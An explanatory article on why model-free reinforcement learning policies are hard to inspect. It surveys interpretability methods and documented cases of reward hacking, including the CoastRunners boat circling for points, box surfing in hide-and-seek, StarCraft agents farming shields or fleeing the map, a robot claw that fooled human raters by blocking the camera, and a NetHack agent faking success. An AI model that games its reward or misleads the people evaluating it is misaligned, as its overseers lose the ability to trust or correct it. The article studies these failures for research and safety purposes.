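# Interpretability and inspectability of model-free reinforcement learning policies

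## What a model-free policy is and why it is hard to inspect

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on (a video game, a robot arm, a simulated road) is its environment. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps the agent's observations to actions. The policy is usually a neural network, in which case the method is called deep reinforcement learning. A model-free agent learns its policy directly from reward, without building an explicit model of how the environment responds. Its network weights contain no readable statement of a goal or of what will happen next.

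Interpretability researchers try to work out what a policy network relies on and what it will do when conditions change. A policy is inspectable if people can examine it before use and then predict how it will behave in new situations. Glanois, Weng and colleagues argue in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that deep reinforcement learning is not yet mature enough for driving or medicine, where people need to inspect a policy before they deploy it.

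### States, rewards and values

At each time step, the environment is in some state $s$ and the agent takes an action $a$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ and returns a number, the reward $r$. A transition function gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function gives the reward. The agent starts without either function. Often it does not receive the full state either. An agent playing a console game, for example, receives the screen image but not the contents of the console's memory.

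Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it arrives one step from now and 8.1 if it arrives in two. Adding up the discounted rewards gives the return,

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

and training searches for a policy with a high expected return. A value function estimates that return. The state value $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards under the current policy. The action value, or Q-value, $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy after that. The difference $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is the advantage of the action, meaning how much better it is than what the policy does on average in that state.

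### How DQN and PPO get from pixels to actions

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which learns Q-values from the screen of an Atari 2600 console. The program shrinks each frame to a greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels and stacks the last four, so the input contains some motion. Two convolutional layers scan the stack for local patterns, a layer of 256 units combines the results, and the last layer outputs a Q-value for each joystick action. To play, the program takes the action with the highest Q-value.

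Training runs as a loop. The agent plays a step, mostly taking its best action but sometimes a random one, and stores the screen, the action, the reward and the next screen in a memory of the latest million frames. It then draws a random batch of 32 stored steps and computes a target for each:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

A small change to the weights moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target $y$. Because $y$ includes the network's own estimate of the next screen's value, a point scored at the end of a rally gradually raises the values of the screens that led up to it. Mnih and colleagues call the algorithm model-free because the network never predicts the next screen, and the stored one is used only to compute $y$.

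DQN beat earlier learning algorithms on six of the seven games Mnih and colleagues tried, and an expert human on three, but two of its design choices make the network harder to inspect. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, describes DQN as end-to-end: it goes from raw pixels to joystick actions with no hand-crafted features. So there is no layer in which a designer has defined "ball" or "paddle". Mnih and colleagues also replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, so that one learning rate would suit all seven games. As a result, the Q-values are not in game points, and the network cannot distinguish a small reward from a large one.

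Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, adjusts the policy directly. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, have the network output a probability for each action. The agent plays for a while, and a learned state-value function supplies the baseline for estimating the advantage $\hat{A}$ of each action it took. Actions with a positive advantage become more probable and actions with a negative one less so. To stop any single round of data from changing the policy too much, PPO maximises

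$$\min\big(\rho \hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

averaged over the steps played, where $\rho$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. Take $\epsilon = 0.2$ and an action that had probability 0.10. If it turned out better than expected, the objective favours raising the probability as far as 0.12 and offers nothing beyond that; if it turned out worse, the incentive stops at 0.08. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, this version averaged 0.82, against −0.39 for the same method without clipping.

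Once training ends, a PPO policy can run without its value function. The remaining network outputs action probabilities, such as 0.7 for "left" and 0.3 for "right", which are even less informative than Q-values.

Model-based reinforcement learning keeps more intermediate information than model-free learning does. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual narrow definition of a world model as a learned transition function together with a reward predictor. An agent can use a world model to try out sequences of actions before it acts, or to generate practice data for a policy. The model keeps predictions of what will happen separate from predictions of reward, but it is often a neural network too, so having one does not by itself make an agent readable.

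### Two worlds with the same value

A Q-value adds an action's immediate reward to the discounted value of what follows. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9. In world A, an action gives no immediate reward but leads to a second state, where the agent receives a reward of 10, so the action's value is $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. In world B, the action gives an immediate reward of 9 and the episode ends, so its value is also 9. A perfectly trained DQN outputs 9 in both worlds, so its output doesn't show whether the value comes from the immediate reward or from a later one.

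With a transition model and a reward model, the difference is plain, and some practical questions can be answered with a line of arithmetic. If something blocks the way to the second state, the action's value falls to 0 in world A and doesn't change in world B. If the designer instead lowers the discount factor to 0.5, the value drops to 5 in world A and stays at 9 in world B. Someone who has only the trained network has to run new trials or train again to get these answers.

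Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that no procedure can, in general, recover the route an agent will take from its values alone. They call this problem value ambiguity. In their counterexample, two actions lead from a start state to two different states, and in each of those the better move gives a reward of 2 and the worse one a reward of 1. With no discounting, the start state and both first actions have value 2, which is consistent with either route.

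Two actions can have similar Q-values even when the rewards expected from them differ in size and timing. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 and 3.52 respectively. The expected discounted rewards at each step are quite different: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26 for going up and 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 for going down. Each Q-value is the sum of the rewards in its list, and they can't be recovered from that sum alone.

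Both groups therefore change what the agent learns. Towers and colleagues widen the output of a DQN so that it predicts the next several rewards separately, and they retrained existing agents for Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman this way with little loss of score. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also splits the Q-value over time, and when the reward has several components, it can show when each one arrives. Yau and colleagues have the agent keep a running estimate of the states it expects to visit, updated alongside the Q-values. In blackjack, an agent trained on a small, fixed set of experiences stopped drawing cards too early because it overestimated the chance of going bust, as its estimate of future states showed. Their guarantee that this estimate agrees with the Q-values holds for lookup tables that start at zero, but not for deep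 networks with random starting weights.

The theorem is also limited to the values a network outputs. The network's hidden layers may carry more information than its last layer does, and the proof does not rule out finding that information there.

### Why the weights are hard to read

The equal-value example illustrates the first difficulty, which is that model-free training merges the environment's dynamics and the reward into one number, or into a preference among actions. This makes faults hard to locate. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a transition model and a separate reward model. Improving the transition model would probably make the agent less clumsy in new surroundings, but if the reward model is biased, it can also do harm by making the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal. An engineer can at least check these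 two models separately, whereas a DQN has neither.

A model-free policy also contains no written goal. The reward function is part of the training set-up, and the weights reflect only its effects. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) stress that a network optimised for a reward may pursue a proxy for it instead. They infer a policy's goal from its behaviour. They formally test whether the policy's actions are more probable if it is maximising some reward function than if it is an unoptimised mechanism, and then which reward functions fit best. They acknowledge that more than one may fit in their own experiments.

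Policies are also hard to inspect because the reason for an action often lies far in the future. Mnih and colleagues note that feedback on a move in an Atari game may come only after many thousands of time steps, yet a DQN computes each move from four frames. Anything that looks like a plan arises from the network and the game interacting over many steps, so an explanation of a single frame can miss it entirely. In one task from Langosco and colleagues, an agent in a maze gathers keys and opens chests, but only opening chests earns a reward. An observer who sees it pick up one key can't tell whether the network treats keys as a means of opening chests or as the goal. In training, chests outnumbered keys two to one, so every key was useful. When the experimenters reversed the ratio, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward.

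The last difficulty is that policies can behave identically throughout training for different reasons. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe two settings of the same network's weights that both do well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training produces depends on the architecture's biases and on chance, including the random starting weights. In another maze from Langosco and colleagues, the reward in training was always a yellow diagonal line, so an agent heading for anything yellow would make the same moves as one heading for the line. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went for the gem in 89% of the trials that counted. The experimenters could not have predicted this from its training score. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) reports the same problem with agents trained to read answers planted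 in the screen, whose play looked just like that of ordinary agents.

The last of the four seems the most serious for safety checks, because collecting more scores from the training distribution does not help with it.

### Three ways to be right for the wrong reason

High reward in training can hide three different faults, and they call for different repairs.

Reward exploitation, often called specification gaming, is earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent flipped the block over instead. In another case, a boat-racing agent circled to hit bonus targets instead of finishing the race. Both policies did what they were rewarded for, so the fault lies in the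 reward, and retraining on the same reward would not remove it.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right action in training but is not what the task is about. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 47 levels of the game Sonic the Hedgehog, with reward for moving forward. Saliency maps, which are heat maps of how much each part of the input affects the output, highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the corner. The timer tracks progress through a familiar level, and an agent that saw only the scoreboard could still learn to reach the target reward. When the experimenters blacked out the scoreboard during training, average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. These results are good evidence that the timer suffices as a cue and that its presence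 lowers reward on unseen levels, but slightly weaker evidence about the original agent, since both checks involved training new ones.

Agents still learn such shortcuts. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained agents on Atari screens with parts masked, using demonstrations from a stronger agent that saw the full screen. The trained agents outscored the stronger one in 7 of 12 games. The paper suggests that the stronger agent relied on spurious parts of the picture, and supports this with saliency maps.

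Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training it had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow. The experimenters then swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it, skilfully avoiding obstacles but losing reward at every wrong sphere, even though its recent reward was part of its input. The reward function was correct throughout. This differs from ordinary failure because the agent kept its skill. When the experimenters instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and pursued nothing in particular. An agent that runs competently past a coin somebody has moved is another example of goal misgeneralisation.

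These categories overlap somewhat. Following the partner is also a shortcut, and a shortcut leads to goal misgeneralisation when the agent keeps its skills in a new setting. Reward exploitation is easier to distinguish, at least if people can agree on what the reward should have been.

### Reading a policy and explaining one

One response to an unreadable policy is to build one that people can read, and the other is to keep it and explain it afterwards. Glanois and colleagues reserve "interpretability" for the first, a property of the model itself, and use "explainability" for the second, an operation carried out on a trained model from outside. The survey's earlier preprint, *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2021), offers two standards for readability. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its computation, and decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation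 makes sense by itself. Simulatability depends on a model's size as much as its type, so a very deep decision tree is not simulatable, while a network with a handful of units may be. The survey also applies the standards separately to an agent's inputs, its transition and reward models, and its decision rule, so an agent may be only partly readable.

Inspecting an existing policy naturally starts with its behaviour. Watching ordinary play takes little effort but reveals little, for the reasons above. Behaviour becomes more informative when someone deliberately changes the environment, as with the misleading partner. The next step is to examine the input, using saliency maps and masking, and then the network's internal activations. A common tool for studying activations is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen concept from them, such as the position of a wall. A successful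 probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the policy uses it.

Researchers can also train a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the network's choices. People can read the tree, but it is a different policy and may choose different actions from the original in the rare situations that matter. The remaining option is to inspect a world model, if the agent has one or researchers can give it one.

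Recent surveys classify the field differently. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers, selected up to 2024, and finds that the dozen surveys before it did not agree on a classification. It groups methods first by what they explain (a whole policy, one stretch of interaction, or a single action) and then by how they explain it. For whole policies, 54 of the works listed learn a readable policy from the start, and 34 build a readable copy of an opaque one, half of them as decision trees. Other methods summarise a policy through selected episodes, put the environment's states and actions into human-readable terms, or provide visual tools for analysis.

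*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) sorts methods by what they identify as important. Feature-level methods identify parts of the input, and state-level methods identify moments. StateMask, a state-level method, trains a second network to replace the policy's actions with random ones wherever this barely affects the final reward. The critical moments are those where the policy's own actions must be kept. Dataset-level methods trace a policy back to the training experiences that shaped it, a place to look that the list above omits. Model-level methods make the policy itself readable.

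Neither scheme classifies methods by whether their explanations are true. An explanation is faithful if it identifies what causes the policy's action. Researchers can test this by deliberately changing the environment, the input or the network and checking whether behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Cheng and colleagues describe the standard test, in which the experimenter removes whatever the explanation identifies as critical and checks that performance drops, then removes what it identifies as unimportant and checks that performance hardly changes. This test is useful but imprecise. Blacking out part of the screen, for example, may produce an image unlike any the policy was trained on, so the score can fall because the image is unfamiliar as well as because information is missing. The total score can also stay the same while many individual actions change.

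## Agents that exploit the score or the simulator

Reward exploitation is hard to spot in a training curve because the curve rises, just as it would if the agent were learning the task. People mostly discover it by watching the agent play. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of machine-learning systems that surprised the people who built them, many of them about agents that earned reward in unintended ways. Dharna and colleagues sort the exploits by whether the flaw is in the reward or the environment. If the reward is flawed, an agent can follow the rules and score well without doing the task, and designers usually change the reward. If the environment is flawed, a bug or missing rule lets the agent skip the hard part even though the reward may be sensible, so designers usually have to fix the environment. Dharna and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary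 is fuzzy, since the reward and the environment define the task together.

### The boat that never finished

CoastRunners is a motorboat racing game. Most players take the goal to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI researchers expected the score to reflect the goal of finishing, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing (*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, 2016).

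An agent trained on the score in a boat-racing game found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. Its score still averaged 20 percent above that of human players, and was higher than a boat could get by completing the course normally.

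Some invented numbers show why circling wins. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 per step. Circling earns 3 points every 10 steps, forever. Racing earns 1 point every 10 steps for 100 steps, and then a bonus of 20 for finishing. Ten steps of discounting multiply a reward by $q = 0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$, so the two policies are worth

$$V_{\text{circle}} = 3(q + q^2 + q^3 + \dots) = \frac{3q}{1-q} \approx 28.4$$

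$$V_{\text{race}} = (q + q^2 + \dots + q^{10}) + 20q^{10} \approx 6.0 + 7.3 = 13.3$$

The bonus is 100 steps away, so discounting cuts it to about 37 percent of its face value. To reverse the agent's choice, the designer would have to raise the bonus above about 61. Making the agent more patient raises this threshold, because the distant laps lose less of their value. With a discount factor of 0.999, the bonus would have to exceed about 319.

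If the targets don't reappear, the boat can collect the lagoon's 3 points only once. They are worth about 2.7, far less than racing. Both versions have the same reward function, a fixed number of points per target, so nobody could have found the exploit by reading the reward function alone. Someone could have done this arithmetic before training if they also knew where the targets were, how soon they came back and how tightly a boat can turn. Dharna and colleagues also conclude that designers have to consider the reward together with the whole environment.

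The agent's behaviour on the screen revealed the problem. The network's weights would have been little help in finding it. A value function might have shown that the agent expected a high score in the lagoon, but a good racer would also expect a high score on the course. The score itself was misleading, since beating humans by 20 percent on a racing benchmark looks like success.

DeepMind's 2020 article on specification gaming describes the points for targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, which is a reward for steps on the way to the goal. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based. In a potential-based scheme, the designer assigns a number to every state, and the agent receives the change in that number at each step. Driving forwards then earns points and driving back loses them, so a full circle earns nothing (ignoring discounting). The CoastRunners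 targets gave points on every lap without any matching deduction.

OpenAI suggested having the agent imitate human players, letting people rate its episodes, or inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games. The researchers thought a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling, which is plausible given how odd it looks. They were more wary of inferring a reward from other games, because that reward could also be wrong in a new game.

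### A definition of a hackable reward

The boat example has two rewards in it: the one the designers wrote and the one they would have wanted. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn the conflict between them into a definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under one reward function and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under another. Given an environment and a set of policies, the two reward functions are hackable if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

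$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Here $J_1$ is the return under the written reward, which Skalse and colleagues call the proxy, and $J_2$ is the return under the true reward. A change from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ looks like an improvement because it raises $J_1$, but it lowers $J_2$. In CoastRunners, the boat races under $\pi$ and circles under $\pi'$.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each room is truly worth 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is safe, because it never ranks two cleaning plans in the opposite order to the true reward, though it scores some unequal plans as equal. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is truly worth twice as much. Small changes in value can also matter.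 Giving 1 for each room is safe if the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but not if the kitchen is worth 3, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (truly worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

By the main theorem, if the set contains every policy, including those that choose actions at random with any probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The argument is easiest for policies that can remember a coin toss. Suppose a proxy reward and a true reward are unhackable, and neither gives every policy the same return. We can blend a policy that is best under both with one that is worst under both by tossing a biased coin before the episode to decide which to follow. Now suppose some other policy earns the same proxy return as a blend with a 30 percent chance of the best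 policy, but the same true return as a blend with a 70 percent chance. A 50 percent blend then beats that policy on the proxy and loses to it on the true reward, so the pair is hackable, which contradicts the assumption. To avoid this contradiction, every policy must match the same blend under both rewards, which makes the two rankings identical. Skalse and colleagues prove the result separately for policies without such a memory.

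Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy doesn't help avoid hackability. Considering only a finite list of policies does help, because every reward function then has another that is unhackable with respect to it, isn't constant, and ranks the policies differently. The cleaning robot, which has eight possible plans, is an example.

The theorem is of limited use to someone inspecting an agent. It implies that almost any simplified reward is hackable in principle, so a designer could have known this about CoastRunners before training. But it doesn't identify the lagoon or show whether training will lead the agent there. Skalse and colleagues state that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking, and cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a deliberately imperfect reward led to hacking in five of nine settings. The definition of hackability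 also includes harmless disagreements between the simplified and true rewards. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change would score badly on the dishes and well on the true reward, but no one expects training to find that policy. Skalse and colleagues recommend training in a controlled setting, then validating the policy itself before deploying it.

### Hide-and-seek in a physics simulator

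In hide-and-seek, the reward was close to what the designers intended, and the unexpected behavior came from the simulator. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in an arena with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Agents could move, grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. For the first 40 percent of each 240-step episode, the seekers couldn't move and nobody received a reward. After that, each hider received 1 at every step when no seeker could see any hider and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. Agents received no direct reward for using boxes or ramps.

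The agents learned by playing against each other (self-play), so both sides faced stronger opponents as training went on. Baker and colleagues used PPO with a discount factor of 0.998. All agents shared one set of policy weights, but each acted on its own observations. These were lists of positions, velocities and sizes rather than pixels, with anything out of view removed. Each input had a plain meaning, but the policy was still a neural network, with 1.6 million parameters in the standard model.

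At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders started building forts from boxes and locking them. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to push a ramp against a fort and jump in. After only 10 million more, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before building. Baker and colleagues believed this would be the last stage.

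After 380 million episodes in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the fort. The researchers call this box surfing. Two rules that are harmless separately make it possible. An agent moves by applying a force to itself, even when it isn't touching the ground, and grabbing an object binds the agent to it. So a seeker that stands on a box and holds it can push itself along and take the box with it. A person on a crate can't do this because they have nothing outside the crate to push against. The hiders eventually responded by locking every box before they built their fort.

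According to Dharna and colleagues, the arena had no boundary in early versions, and the hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards with it forever, staying out of sight. The researchers added walls and a penalty for leaving the play area, which in the published version is −10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square. Packt Hub, summarising the project when it came out, describes the endless running as happening only rarely, so the strategy may have been less reliable than Dharna and colleagues' later account suggests. The hiders also found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, the simulator's handling of contacts let it pass through the wall and out of the arena, which removed it permanently.

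In a variant of the game, Baker and colleagues scattered 50 food pellets around the arena and rewarded hiders for keeping seekers from eating them. They expected the hiders to build large forts around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers were still immobile and walled them in with boxes. This strategy was unexpected, but calling it an exploit seems wrong, because it protected the food very well, broke no rule of physics and arguably satisfied the purpose of the reward.

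The reward function contains no trace of box surfing. The designers had put both of the rules behind it in the environment, and in principle someone could have noticed in advance what the rules allow in combination, but no one did. OpenAI's post on the project says that the researchers did not know their environment supported some of the strategies. A shorter training run would not have exposed the problem, because at 300 million episodes the agents had not yet found the flaw in the simulator.

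The usual training statistics were not much better. Since one team's gain is the other's loss, a flat reward can mean that both teams are improving or that neither is. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered the defence against surfing, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock all the boxes. Baker and colleagues also tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked. When surfing began, box movement during the main part of the game rose slightly. Surfing could explain the rise, but so could seekers pushing boxes around, and one has to watch the game to tell which it was.

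### Testing what the hiders and seekers had learned

Baker and colleagues recognised that watching agents would become impractical as environments grew, and proposed transfer tests instead. They took a network trained on hide-and-seek, replaced its final layer with a new one, and trained it further on a new task with the same kinds of objects. They compared it with a network trained from scratch and with one pretrained using count-based exploration, which rewards reaching rarely visited states. If the hide-and-seek network learned faster or ended up better, it had presumably learned something useful from hide-and-seek.

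| Test | Task | Result for the hide-and-seek network |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes slide behind walls to the left or right, then report how many went each way | Slightly worse than count-based exploration |
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover, using ramps to change rooms | Slightly better than both |
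| Construction from blueprint | Place boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Enclose a cylinder with boxes | Same final reward as training from scratch, but slightly slower to learn |

Even after hundreds of millions of episodes in which they built shelters, the agents had no advantage in learning to build one around a cylinder. Baker and colleagues think the agents' skills were tied to the rest of the game and hard to reuse, and that the successes on other tests came from reusing features of the input rather than skills. The tests don't distinguish this from other explanations, such as something important being lost when the final layer was replaced.

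They also ran the tests on networks from each of the six stages. On lock and return, performance rose with every stage, and the final network did 20 percent better than the first. Agents from the running-and-chasing stage were very good at object counting, but later ones lost the ability. On the two building tasks, the stage made little difference, and a network from before any tool use did about as well as the rest.

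Of the five tasks, object counting comes closest to inspecting the network's internals. The experimenters froze the policy and trained only a probe on its memory, to see whether the network retained the number of hidden boxes. The other four tasks measure how quickly further training produces a new behaviour. None of the five would have revealed box surfing, because they all test abilities the researchers had already thought of.

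### Two exploits in StarCraft

Agents trained on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark released in 2019, found one exploit of each kind. The benchmark stages small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II and has a separate reinforcement learning agent control each unit. Mikayel Samvelyan and Jakob Foerster, who were involved in the benchmark, described the exploits to Dharna and colleagues.

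The first was a flaw in the reward. To give the agents frequent feedback, the designers rewarded them for damaging enemy units' health or shields. But the shields of one faction, the Protoss, grow back. The agents learned to put off killing a Protoss unit, let its shield recover and then shoot the shield down again. Suppose, for illustration, that the unit has 100 points of health and 50 of shield. Killing it straight away gives a reward of 150, and every extra round of waiting and shooting adds another 50. The lagoon example has the same structure. Subtracting 50 when the shield recovered would have cancelled the gain from each cycle.

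Of the exploits here, this may have been the easiest to catch by reading. A reviewer needed only the reward function and a fact about the game that any regular player knows. The trained weights would have added nothing. Samvelyan does not mention in the account how the team noticed the problem.

Foerster describes agents that exploited the environment. In early experiments without the extra rewards for damage, the team saw rewards going up and assumed that the agents were learning to fight. When they looked at the behaviour, they found that the agents were running out of the area in which the training program controlled them. Outside it, StarCraft II's built-in computer opponent, a fairly competent player, took control of the agents and won battles for them.

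Inspecting the reward function would not have revealed this problem, because it rewarded winning, which was what the designers wanted. They would have had to examine how the training program handed units back to the game, and they had no obvious reason to look there. A readable policy might well have helped, because "walk to the edge of the map" is a suspicious rule for a soldier, even to someone who doesn't know what happens at the edge. The actual policy was a network, so the team discovered the behavior by watching the agent.

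The designers repaired the fault by changing how the boundary worked. Dharna and colleagues point out that if the designers had instead penalised the agents for leaving, the case would have counted as a flawed reward. Their classification therefore depends partly on the repair chosen. The fix for running away in hide-and-seek changed both the arena and the reward, which shows that the distinction matters little. The classification is still a useful guide to where to look for faults. For instance, an agent trained inside a neural network that had learned to simulate the game Doom exploited this environment by moving so that the monsters never fired.

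### When the judge is a person, or a game score

Watching an agent does not always reveal that it is exploiting its reward. In 2017, OpenAI researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which was closer to the goal. The program learned a reward from their answers. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the viewers saw the scene from only one angle, and the agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

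The reward came from a learned model of what the viewers preferred, so there was no written reward function to check beforehand. Reading that model's weights would have been as hard as reading the policy's. A designer could have foreseen the trouble by thinking about the camera, since one viewpoint can't distinguish a claw around an object from a claw in front of it. Watching the screen had exposed the boat and the StarCraft units, but it wasn't a reliable check here because the agent had learned to look right on screen. Checking the claw required information from outside the video, such as a second angle or the object's position in the simulator.

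In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, a player wins by retrieving an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and returning to the surface. This is so difficult that an agent rewarded only for winning has nothing to learn from. Researchers commonly use the game's score instead, which includes points for killing monsters, collecting gold and descending. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters as they appeared. Similarly, agents in the Atari game Kangaroo punch monkeys for points instead of climbing to rescue the joey. Anyone who read NetHack's scoring rules could have predicted that staying on the early levels would earn points, but it takes experiments to find out whether it earns more than going deeper, because that depends on how often an agent dies there.

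A later NetHack exploit was much harder to foresee. Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down, with extra rewards based on a language model's judgement of progress. The agent succeeded 40 percent of the time, where earlier methods had often failed. When the researchers examined its episodes, they found that it was staying on the first level and hunting for a yellow mould, which causes hallucinations when eaten. A hallucinating player sees each monster change into a random other one at every step. Eventually a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, and the environment's test counted this as success. Agents trained on the same task with earlier algorithms had not found this exploit.

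### Whether to blame the designer

These failures could be blamed on human carelessness. Each agent maximised the reward it received in the environment it had. One designer rewarded shield damage in a game where shields grow back, and another showed the viewers a claw from only one side. On this view, the remedy is to write better rewards and test simulators properly, and the policies themselves are not especially mysterious.

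Dharna and colleagues reject this objection. They reply that experienced developers have learned to expect loopholes in most reward functions. In their view, a new objective needs repeated testing, and designers should continue to distrust it even after extensive experiments. The Oracle task supports them, because earlier algorithms had not exploited it but a more capable one did. So does box surfing, which surprised the people who had built the environment. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues also supports them, though it concerns what is possible over all policies, not what training is likely to find.

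The reply seems right about surfing but rather weak about the shields, where an hour with the reward function and a StarCraft player would probably have been enough to foresee the exploit. Deciding who is at fault doesn't help predict what a trained policy will do. A designer who accepts full responsibility for the lagoon exploit still needs a way to find the next one, and neither the score nor the weights provide it.

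It is also unclear how common these exploits are. Dharna and colleagues gathered their accounts because they were surprising, and 16 of the 26 are new recollections from the scientists involved. The accounts are good evidence that such exploits happen in many different systems, but they can't be used to estimate a rate because the collection leaves out uneventful training runs. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that reward hacking had so far usually been avoidable in practice, with some care.

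Relying on people to watch for exploits is a more lasting problem. Dharna and colleagues argue that people can't inspect enough behaviour to keep up with the exploits that more capable systems may find, and that a system can learn to mislead them, as the claw did. They suggest automated defences that adapt as new exploits appear, but acknowledge that agents may learn to exploit these defences too.

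## Heat maps of Breakout agents and how they were tested

Saliency maps are meant to show which parts of the screen an agent relies on, which is hard to tell from watching it play. Much of the argument about whether to trust them concerns Breakout, an Atari game in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play while it knocks bricks out of a wall near the top of the screen.

### Blurring one patch at a time

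Sam Greydanus and colleagues set out a simple way of making these maps in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. Their network outputs a number for each action, called a logit, which a final step converts into a probability. It also outputs an estimate of the state's value. It receives one greyscale frame of 80 by 80 pixels at a time and keeps a memory of earlier ones. To make a map for one frame $I$, the program does the following:

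1. It makes a blurred copy of the frame, $A$.
2. It picks a point $(i,j)$ and mixes the two images, using the blurred copy near the point and the original elsewhere:

$$\Phi(I,i,j) = I \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M$$

Here $M$ is a mask that is highest at the chosen point and fades to nearly 0 over several pixels, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel.

3. It runs the network again on the altered frame, leaving the earlier frames as they were.
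4. It measures how far the logits $\pi_u$ have moved:

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(\Phi(I,i,j)) \rVert^2$$

5. It repeats this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 runs, and then stretches the grid of scores over the screen as a colour.

If blurring the ball barely changes the logits, the ball's exact position presumably matters little to the current move. A second map uses the change in the value estimate instead of the change in the logits.

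The formula can give a patch a high score even when blurring it leaves the action probabilities unchanged. Suppose the logits for three actions are 2, 1 and 0. If blurring one patch changes them to 1, 1 and 0, the patch scores 0.5, and the probability of the first action falls from 67 to 42 percent. If blurring another patch changes them to 3, 2 and 1, that patch scores 1.5, but the probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the differences between logits. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they produced sharper maps than probabilities did.

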